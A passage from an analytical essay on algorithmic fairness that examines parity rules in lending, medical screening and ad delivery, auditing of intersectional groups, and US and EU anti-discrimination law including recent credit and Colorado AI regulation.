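Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed lending one step past the decision. In their main example, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. Someone who repays with probability ρ can then expect a change of

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

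which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is more cautious than that, because a default costs it the money it lent and a repaid loan earns it only the interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. Left alone, it never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away applicants between 67% and 80% who could expect to gain from a loan.

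Whether a parity rule helps depends on how far below 80% it pushes the bank. In a hypothetical example, a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, 20 at each of five levels of risk, and the bank approves the safest first.

| Applicants approved | Repayment chance of the last 20 | Expected change in their scores | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40 | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
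| 60 | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80 | 50% | −37.5 | +3.75 |
| 100 | 30% | −82.5 | −12.75 |

With no rule, the bank approves 20 applicants, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If parity with another group raises approvals to 40, the average gain grows to 14.25 points. Approvals beyond 40 reduce the gain, because a loan is expected to lower the scores of applicants further down the list. At 80 approvals the gain is only 3.75 points, less than with no rule, and at 100 the group's average score falls.

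A bank under a parity rule must approve both groups at the same rate. When the disadvantaged group is small, the most profitable shared rate is close to the one the bank would choose for the other group alone, so small minorities are most at risk of being lent too much.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times as much, equal approval rates did not lower it, because a bank facing such losses lends to fewer people in either group. Approving the same share of each group's good payers never lowered the average in these simulations. But if a bank already approves a larger share of good payers in the disadvantaged group, this rule can make it lend less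 to that group.

The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. A loan for the deposit could have kept Young's Sandy and her children housed even if she later defaulted, but the model would count only the default.

### Applicants who come back

Being refused a loan can also harm applicants. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same kind of lending model to study what happens when applicants return with changed scores. Its main simulations assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. Under that assumption, a loan is better for an applicant's score, on average, than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44%. If refusals left scores unchanged, that chance would have to be above 67%.

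An egalitarian lender tries to close the gap in approval rates, which can mean refusing more of the advantaged group. A Rawlsian lender, named after John Rawls, tries to improve the position of the worse-served group and never lowers anyone's approval rate. Fairness can be profitable for the Rawlsian lender, because an applicant just below the break-even point costs almost nothing in expected losses, and if she repays, she returns as a customer who makes the lender money.

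In a simulation with 500,000 applicants, the most profitable score threshold for Black applicants was about 655 before anyone's score changed. When repayment added 75 points, for every policy that set this threshold between about 580 and 655, some fairer policy was better for the lender or Black applicants and worse for neither. The threshold for white applicants did not change. But under the egalitarian aim, it rose from around 600 to 700, and the lender lost so much business that it did best by ignoring fairness.

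These comparisons count the lender's results only after scores have changed, so they leave out any losses from the first round of loans. A lender can also gain without borrowers benefiting. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which scores could only fall, and judged the lender by how many applicants it classified correctly. Lending to more Black applicants improved its accuracy because many of them defaulted, and the lender could then correctly reject them.

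### Who should have a diabetes test?

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that blindness, equal decision rates and equal error rates can each leave members of every group worse off. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in an American health survey and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%.

A race-blind model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk of diabetes for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, too low to recommend a test, although nearly 2% of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9%, but the true risk was 1.3%. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed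 a useful test, and about 9% of white patients were sent for a test whose drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits.

Adding race to the model corrects those errors, but then 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are screened. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. They would then screen more white people who don't need screening and miss Asian people who do.

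Equalizing error rates has much the same effect. With a single risk threshold of 1.5% for testing, doctors miss 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Setting the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients makes both rates 0.7%. Asian patients whose risk is between 1.5% and 2.5% then lose their test and get nothing in exchange.

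In this example nobody competes for a test, so the best rule for each patient is also the best for each group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add a case where money is limited. A court has $10,000 for rides to help people attend their hearings, and Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In a simulation, funding the cheapest rides produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produced 710. Of 144 Americans who saw a similar choice, only 19% preferred the plan with the most appearances. Many people might think it fair to give up 20 appearances for an equal split, but it is hard to name anyone who benefits from equal screening rates.

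### Levelling down

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients will develop lung cancer, and a screening program identifies 700 of the Black patients and 900 of the white ones. Its developers flag more borderline Black patients, which raises the number identified to 800. Flagging even more would send too many healthy people for scans. The developers could still close the remaining gap by missing another 100 white patients, but that would help no Black patient.

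*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls the last step levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. I adapted this case from that paper. A university that takes 15 places from group A and gives them to group B isn't levelling down, because group B benefits, though the transfer may still be objectionable for other reasons.

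Parity software tends to raise the rate for one group and lower it for the other until they are equal. A parity rule doesn't specify how high the rates should be, and developers also want to keep as much accuracy as possible, which means changing the least certain decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. The worse-served group did gain in those runs, but the researchers object that the other group's loss was avoidable. Developers can easily overlook that loss because they usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's own rate.

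Newer tests have produced worse results. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a method that equalised error rates by adjusting thresholds. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served combination of groups, with similar losses everywhere.

The size of the original gap between groups seems to affect whether these rules help. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations of a similar method. In an agricultural dataset, the method widened the gap in selection rates from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. It helped in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was above 20 points, and backfired in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to measure the gap before trying to close it.

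Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with minimum rates. For example, the screening program might have to find at least 80% of future cancers in every group. Its developers would then have a reason to improve detection for Black patients, but no reason to worsen it for white patients. Minimum rates work less well for university admissions because places are limited, so raising one group's admission rate lowers another's.

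### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has applied a parity rule to housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram since it settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice in 2022. It must keep the mix of people who see each housing advertisement close to the mix of people eligible to see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and the views go 40% to men and 60% to women, the difference is 10%. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the difference must stay within 10% for 91.7% of them by sex and for 81% by estimated race. Meta meets these targets by adjusting how much it bids to show an advertisement to each user.

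Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system on and one with it off. The system worked by its own standard. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the difference always exceeded 10% with the system off and never did with it on. But with the system on, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. For a hair product that Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons.

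Each advertisement had a budget of only $20, and the two versions in a pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference. The loss was also avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another remedy. In its simulations, a parity rule reduced the benefit to men and did nothing for women, but requiring the platform to keep the total number of views constant prevented this and made the platform bear the cost.

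### Merit, inequality and power

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) propose measuring a system's effect on inequality directly. Most fairness measures compare people of equal merit, where merit means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. An employer who predicts productivity perfectly and hires for profit therefore counts as fair under these measures, however unequal the result.

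One of their examples can be reduced to four applicants, one productive and one unproductive from each of two groups. Advantaged applicants start with an income of 1, disadvantaged applicants start with 0, and a job adds 1. While a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people lasts, the employer hires both of them and the productive advantaged applicant. The advantaged applicants end up with 2 and 1, and the disadvantaged applicants with 1 each. This hiring is unfair by the standard of calibration, because only half the disadvantaged employees are productive. Ending the subsidy makes the hiring fair by that standard, but the four incomes become 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their variance rises from 3/16 to 1/2. These figures leave out whoever paid for the subsidy, but they show how a fairness measure that covers only the hiring decision can improve while income inequality grows.

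Kasy and Abebe also estimated jail time under three versions of the COMPAS scores. With the actual scores, Black defendants spent about 23 days longer in jail than white defendants. Lowering Black defendants' scores by one point and raising white defendants' scores by one point would cut the difference to 12 days. Perfect prediction would fully satisfy calibration, but the difference would stay at 23 days and average jail time would rise from 44 days to 57. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with similar records, scores vary as if by chance.

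They are also concerned with who chooses the goal. They infer from decisions how much the decision-maker implicitly values each person's gains. Suppose a training programme costs £100 a place, and it accepts a man who would gain £50 but refuses a woman who would gain £200. These decisions make sense only if each pound he gains counts for more than £2 and each pound she gains counts for less than 50p, which means his gains are valued at over four times hers. The people running the programme may not hold that view, but the woman can now dispute a specific figure.

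### Black women in a system that passes twice

Kasy and Abebe also object that parity between groups permits any amount of inequality within them. The objection matters most for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 400 places.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| **White** | 180 of 400 (45%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
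| **All** | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The system satisfies statistical parity by sex and by race, but it admits Black women at half the overall rate and a third of the rate for Black men. An auditor who checks only the overall rates for each sex and each race would repeat the mistake Crenshaw found in the courts.

Checking every combination of attributes soon leaves groups too small to distinguish bias from chance. The 100 Black women in this example are enough, since a system that gave every applicant a 40% chance of admission would admit 20 or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 times. Adding four more two-valued attributes divides the 1,000 applicants into 64 groups with an average of under 16 members. If the system admits three members of a 15-person group, the rate is again 20%, but chance alone would produce a result that low about 9% of the time.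 An auditor who tests all 64 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about three false alarms from a system with no bias.

Ferrara calculates the smallest share of rejections that would count as evidence of bias for a group of a given size. In a very small group, even rejecting every member would not be enough. For example, a system that rejects 60% of all applicants would, without any bias, reject all five members of a group of five 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵), which is above the 5% standard. Including very small groups can also change whether a method appears to help or harm. In one test in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the parity method appeared to widen the largest gap from 30 percentage points to 37, but among groups with at least 30 records the gap fell to 8.

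*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) lists several methods for auditing many groups at once. One is to check only the worst-served combination. Another, differential fairness, limits the ratio between any two combinations' rates; the largest such ratio in the table is 3, between Black men and Black women. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. A developer typically searches for a group whose scores are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats the search until no large error remains. Because multicalibration is a form of calibration, it would allow the 20% rate if few Black women were recorded as qualified.

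*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes penalising a gap between groups during training only to the extent that the evidence for it is reliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) combines Bayesian estimates with error bounds meant to hold for very small groups. Both methods reduce false alarms, but they can't add information about people who aren't in the data, and real mistreatment of a small group may take longer to detect.

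### Contested targets and countable rules

Defenders of parity can reply that these calculations of benefit depend on which outcome someone chose to predict. Marilyn Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, shares Chouldechova's doubts about using arrests to measure crime. Credit records can also mislead. If applicants whom the bank rates at 60% would actually repay 75% of the time, a loan raises their scores by 18.75 points on average instead of lowering them by 15. Liu and colleagues accept this point and show that parity helps a group under a wider range of conditions when the bank underestimates how likely its members are to repay.

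The reply is much weaker for diabetes, which a blood test can detect. The choice of record still matters, though. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated risk for all patients, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. But doubts about a target don't necessarily support parity. Zhang uses them to argue for lowering Black defendants' risk scores, on the grounds that jail does more damage to people whom society already denies equal standing.

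Others value a rule for its own sake. A doctor might refuse to use race in any formula because doing so encourages people to believe in inherent racial differences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider that position defensible, as long as its supporters acknowledge the diagnoses this would miss.

Parity is also easier to enforce than a rule based on forecasts of welfare. A regulator can check approval rates by counting, but applying Liu and colleagues' model would require knowing how a loan would change each borrower's score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns these effects from records of earlier decisions, without needing a formula for them, but a lender offering a new kind of loan has no such records.

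Meta's settlement shows how a rule based on counting can fail. Its outside reviewer recalculates the differences from figures that Meta supplies and has little means of checking them. The rule counts views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would satisfy it. It also counts advertisements regardless of their size, so Meta could exempt the biggest. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta has exploited either gap. They recommend counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for large and small advertisers, and not letting the total number of views fall, all of which a regulator could also check by counting.

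## What does the law permit?

A regulator's count of approvals matters only if a law attaches consequences to it. US lawyers use "disparate treatment" for treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and "disparate impact" for a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Counting approvals can reveal disparate impact, but under a federal rule in effect since 21 July 2026, the main US law on credit discrimination no longer covers disparate impact. The European Union still prohibits the equivalent, which it calls indirect discrimination. In July 2026, it also allowed more developers to use sensitive data to look for bias.

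### Duke Power's diplomas

The ban on disparate treatment closely matches equal treatment of inputs. An employer violates it by using a woman's sex to score her differently from a man with the same record, even if the aim is to help her.

The idea of disparate impact comes from Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal in 1965, the company began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of the department, and made new applicants for better jobs pass two aptitude tests as well. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that intent didn't matter. The company had to drop the requirements unless they measured people's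 ability to do the job.

An employee who brings such a case today must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by proposing an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to adopt. As a rough guide, federal agencies treat a gap as substantial when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

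Suppose the 200 applicants in the earlier example are applying for jobs, and the employer hires 60 from group A and 30 from group B. B's rate is half of A's, so the employer has to justify its method. It can do so if its records are accurate, because it hired exactly the qualified people. But if assessors wrongly marked down 15 of the B applicants, the employer can't justify its method, because the records don't measure ability to do the job. A disparate-impact case therefore begins by comparing outcomes, as redistributive fairness does, but the result depends on whether the employer measured that ability. An employer can usually justify using accurate records, even if they reflect unequal schooling.

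### New Haven throws out a test

The two doctrines conflict when someone uses race or sex to reduce a disparate impact. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion. Under the city's rules, the results made 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates eligible for the vacancies. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment, and in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) the Supreme Court decided for them by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

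Congress had already restricted a more direct remedy in 1991, when it barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A threshold five points lower for group B would break this rule. The extra points that Davis and colleagues wanted Amazon's program to give women would most likely break it too.

The majority in Ricci allowed employers to consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair chance. With software, it is hard to separate designing a test from acting on its results. A developer trains one model, sees a racial gap in its results, trains another and keeps the one with the smaller gap. No applicant has yet received a score, so this looks like design. But the developer has also chosen the model partly for its racial results, which is close to what New Haven did.

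Human selectors have had more freedom, at least to consider sex. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a California county's promotion of Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. No woman held any of the county's 238 skilled craft jobs, and its managers had weighed her sex as one factor among several. The law forbids changing a woman's test score but has let an employer consider her sex alongside it. A system that combines every consideration into a single number cannot keep the two separate.

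### Harvard and North Carolina

In 2023 the Supreme Court ended most use of race in university admissions. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had treated race as one factor among many. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that courts could not measure progress towards aims such as training future leaders, and that the universities had set no date for ending the practice. He also thought they were stereotyping applicants by assuming that people of one race bring the same perspective. He argued that because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants had to be a disadvantage for others.

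In the ruling, Roberts accepted that an institution may still have a sufficient reason to use race if it is remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The kidney network similarly corrected a documented harm by a known amount. A university with a long record of exclusion could try the same argument, but it would have to connect the remedy to that record, and a plan to choose a whole class by race would almost certainly fail. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, argued that race still matters in people's lives even if the law treats it as irrelevant.

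Universities may still give credit for what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, provided they are rewarding her courage or determination and not her race. A university that used a language model to score essays would struggle to prove that it was rewarding those qualities and not race, since the hiring models inferred race from a college's name without mentioning race in their reasoning.

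Changing the criteria for everyone is legally safer. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils of each middle school. The share of offers going to Asian American pupils fell from 73% to 54%, and a parents' group sued. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The policy treated applicants equally in the sense of being blind to race, since the selectors didn't know it, but the parents objected that the school board had chosen the policy for its racial effect.

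### What lenders do with both doctrines

US lenders have had to satisfy both doctrines for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, consultants and regulators about how lenders do this. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The team first rates a model by how much it affects customers. It then checks the model's inputs for protected attributes and close proxies, and asks whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs.

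Lenders usually also test their loan approval and pricing models for disparate impact. Outside mortgages, they seldom have customers' race on record, so to look for bias they estimate it from surname and address, much as the program at St George's did for a different purpose.

The adverse impact ratio, a common measure, compares approval rates. If a bank approves 55% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 40/55, or 0.73. One lawyer's institution used a more lenient test. It compared the gap between the default rates a model predicted for Black and white borrowers with the gap in the institution's records, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap was no wider. Wachter and colleagues would call this test bias preserving.

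When a model fails, the team looks for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. An engineer called this an old method that no longer works, and Gillis's experiment partly supports this view, since a gap remained after she removed ten inputs. A few lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the best. If the bank found a model that approved 54% of men and 46% of women, a ratio of 0.85, while AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79, it could adopt that model under a 2% tolerance. Several lenders tolerated no loss, although one consultant complained that the same companies let a model's performance drift down by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it.

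Fear of disparate treatment affects the whole search. Many lenders withhold race and sex data from the people who build models, and sometimes withhold the test results too. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another left a company partly because of this separation. One bank gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, because after 150 runs they might have been able to infer the racial data. Elsewhere, lawyers approved a search that used group results only to choose among finished models. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal conflict and use weaker methods as a result.

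Inspections seem to have motivated this work more than lawsuits did. Employment regulators mostly wait for a complaint, but lending regulators send examiners whether or not they suspect anything. One lawyer said their bank searched for better models mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. Inspections also encouraged some teams to spend their effort documenting why a gap was acceptable. One lawyer's bank often skipped the tests for models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify those models.

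The interviews are good evidence of what lenders do, but not of how much discrimination this prevents. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from a small lender, and people may describe their own compliance work generously.

### The end of the effects test

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But the government can stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and agencies can change their interpretation of a statute where the liability depends on it.

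Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it to race and other attributes in 1976. Since 1977, the regulation under the Act had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), replaces the test with a statement that the Act does not recognise it.

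The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability under laws that, unlike the Act, contain wording about effects. Under those laws, employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and landlords may not "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

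Opponents replied that "on the basis of" can cover effects, and that Congress chose these words soon after Griggs. Their best evidence is a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and use Griggs as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives more weight to the statute. The difference in wording is real, and judges who put text first will probably agree with the CFPB, but those who accept a committee's account of what Congress meant have a good reason not to. The two sides also disagree about earlier decisions. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found disparate impact covered, whereas the CFPB maintains that no court has specifically held so.

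The CFPB also worries that lenders will consider race to avoid liability. Critics pointed out that the agency gave no examples. The interviews partly support this worry, since some lenders compare results across racial groups when choosing a model. But the interviews also show that lenders work hard to keep race out of the model itself.

The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws, so mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims. Its effect should be greatest on credit cards, car loans and business loans. Intentional discrimination, including through a proxy, remains illegal in all these kinds of lending. An anonymous commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes because of the remaining laws. The interviews suggest that some may drop them, because many lenders did the work only when federal examiners made them.

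### Credit programmes for particular groups

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act explicitly allows an exception to equal treatment. A profit-making lender may run a special purpose credit programme to meet "special social needs" if it follows the regulator's standards. Under the old standards, the lender needed a written plan showing that the people it wanted to help would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. It could then limit the programme to people who shared a protected attribute, for example by offering Black first-time buyers a mortgage with a smaller deposit.

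Under the new rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, such lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB then withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing the programmes, calling it "now outdated".

A bank could still help first-time buyers with little family wealth, whatever their race. But like Lee's extra university places, such a programme would respond to present circumstances rather than past exclusion, so it would work badly as reparation.

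Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs began the first in Washington on 27 May with their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted with some surprise that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers brought the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. Whoever loses in Washington will probably appeal, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court.

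Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes a lawyer for the plaintiffs who credits the old regulation with reducing discrimination. He also reports that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. The gap is evidence of a continuing problem but not that the regulation helped, and a critic could cite it as evidence that the regulation failed. Supporters of the new rule predicted more flexible lending and more products. Researchers could test this prediction with data on lending after July 2026, though for loans other than mortgages they would have to estimate borrowers' race, as the lenders do.

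### Colorado's exemption for redress

A 2024 Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when they developed or used high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or housing. It exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company could therefore pursue redistributive fairness without breaking this law, but it still had to comply with federal law.

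Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, before it took effect. xAI argued that the law violated equal protection, compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Its core argument, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, was that the law pressed companies to decide by race and sex, without any court having found that they had done anything unlawful. The department said that companies had to monitor their systems' results, assess the risk of unlawful differences and take corrective action. It argued that some differences between groups will always appear, and that a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear.

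The argument is weakest where it moves from monitoring differences to eliminating them. Lenders have faced a similar duty for decades, and many of those that Black and colleagues describe kept the gap and wrote a justification for it. The exemption was easier to challenge, because it allowed a company to favour applicants by race for one purpose and penalised it for doing so for another. After the 2023 ruling, a state university could hardly adopt such a preference itself, but the court has not decided whether a state may decline to punish private companies that do.

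Colorado has since replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments to notices, record-keeping and consumer rights. Developers and companies that use the systems can both be liable for discrimination, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that a contract clause is void if it makes one party pay for the other's discriminatory acts, so a software vendor can't shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the employer who bought its product.

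The replacement removes much of what the Justice Department objected to, since its complaint focused on the duty to monitor and correct results, but the lawsuit remains open. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, and that the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. But a court order of 27 April also covers any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't act on any violation that occurs until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no request by 16 November. Companies will therefore probably have to comply in January with a law that the state can't yet enforce.

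### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected attribute. A neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. In employment, the protected attributes include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For credit and other services, the EU's directives cover only sex and ethnic origin.

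The leading case concerned Bilka, a German department store that paid pensions to part-time employees only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years over a 20-year period. Most part-timers were women, often because they were looking after children. In 1986 the Court of Justice held that the store had to show a real business need and that excluding part-timers was necessary to meet it. A US employee who accepts that a rule serves the business must propose a better alternative, whereas a European employer must show that the rule was necessary. A bank in Europe that scores applicants on unbroken employment would therefore have to justify that input if it put women at a disadvantage, and evidence that it predicts repayment might not be enough if another input predicted repayment equally well.

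The Court of Justice also avoided the problem that divided American feminists over pregnancy. In 1990 it ruled on the case of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch youth centre had refused to hire because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her leave. All the candidates were women, so she would have lost under the reasoning in Geduldig. The Court held that because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, the refusal was direct sex discrimination, and no comparison with a man was necessary.

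### Positive action and tied scores

The EU treaties allow member states to keep or adopt "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex at work, a policy known as positive action. The Court of Justice has set narrow limits on it. In 1995 it rejected a law in Bremen that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts. Two years later it accepted a similar law from North Rhine-Westphalia, another German state, because that law allowed the man to be chosen if his individual circumstances justified it. The judges reasoned that equal qualifications don't guarantee women equal chances, because employers often prefer men in the expectation that women will interrupt their careers.

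In Abrahamsson (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule under which a sufficiently qualified woman was given a professorship over a better qualified man unless he was far better qualified. The Court would accept a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent" merit if each had been assessed objectively.

In the earlier example of eight applicants, an employer therefore couldn't choose B78 over A80 merely by lowering the threshold for B. Software that calculates scores to three decimal places will hardly ever produce a tie, so positive action would change almost nothing. But if the employer can show that its test doesn't reliably distinguish scores within three points of each other, B78 and A80 may have substantially equivalent merit, and the employer can prefer B78 after considering both individually. The wider the range of scores treated as equivalent, the more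 the employer can redistribute. A program that applied the preference automatically, with nobody considering A80's circumstances, would have the same flaw as the Bremen law.

The Court has been more permissive about measures that provide supporting resources. In Lommers (2002), it let a Dutch ministry reserve subsidised nursery places for women on its staff, provided that men bringing up children alone could apply on the same terms. The judges recognised that the scheme might reinforce the idea that childcare is women's work. Fredman has the same concern about welfare payments to mothers.

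### Is the aim substantive equality?

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so institutions should help dismantle existing inequality as well as avoid adding to it. They cite the ban on indirect discrimination, the permission for positive action, and the Court's repeated references to equality in practice. They conclude that a developer who tests a system only with bias-preserving measures needs a legal justification for that choice, because those measures treat an unequal status quo as neutral. They don't claim that every such measure is illegal.

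The case of CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, supports them. The company fixed meters on poles six or seven metres high in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, while customers elsewhere had theirs at eye level. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read hers. In 2015 the Court let her rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination and emphasised how offensive and stigmatising the practice was for the whole district. It considered the group's standing as well as the company's treatment of one customer.

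Other decisions fit formal equality better. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices, even where accurate statistics showed different risks. The American litigators of the 1970s would have approved. But the ruling also ended cheaper car insurance for young women, so it did little to remedy women's disadvantage.

Parris (2016) raises a larger doubt about whether the law covers discrimination on combined grounds. Trinity College Dublin's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris, who was gay, turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011. No gay man of his age could have met the condition, just as no Black woman at General Motors could have been hired in 1955. The Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation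 or by age, and refused to find any in the combination, which is the same reasoning Crenshaw had criticised American judges for in 1989.

EU law permits positive action but does not generally require it. A bank that does nothing about an accurate but unequal record breaks the law only if the record has an unjustified effect, and predicting repayment is plainly a legitimate aim. Wachter and colleagues seem right that European judges can demand more of such a bank than most American judges would. The court decisions don't support the stronger conclusion that the bank must work to change the inequality behind its records.

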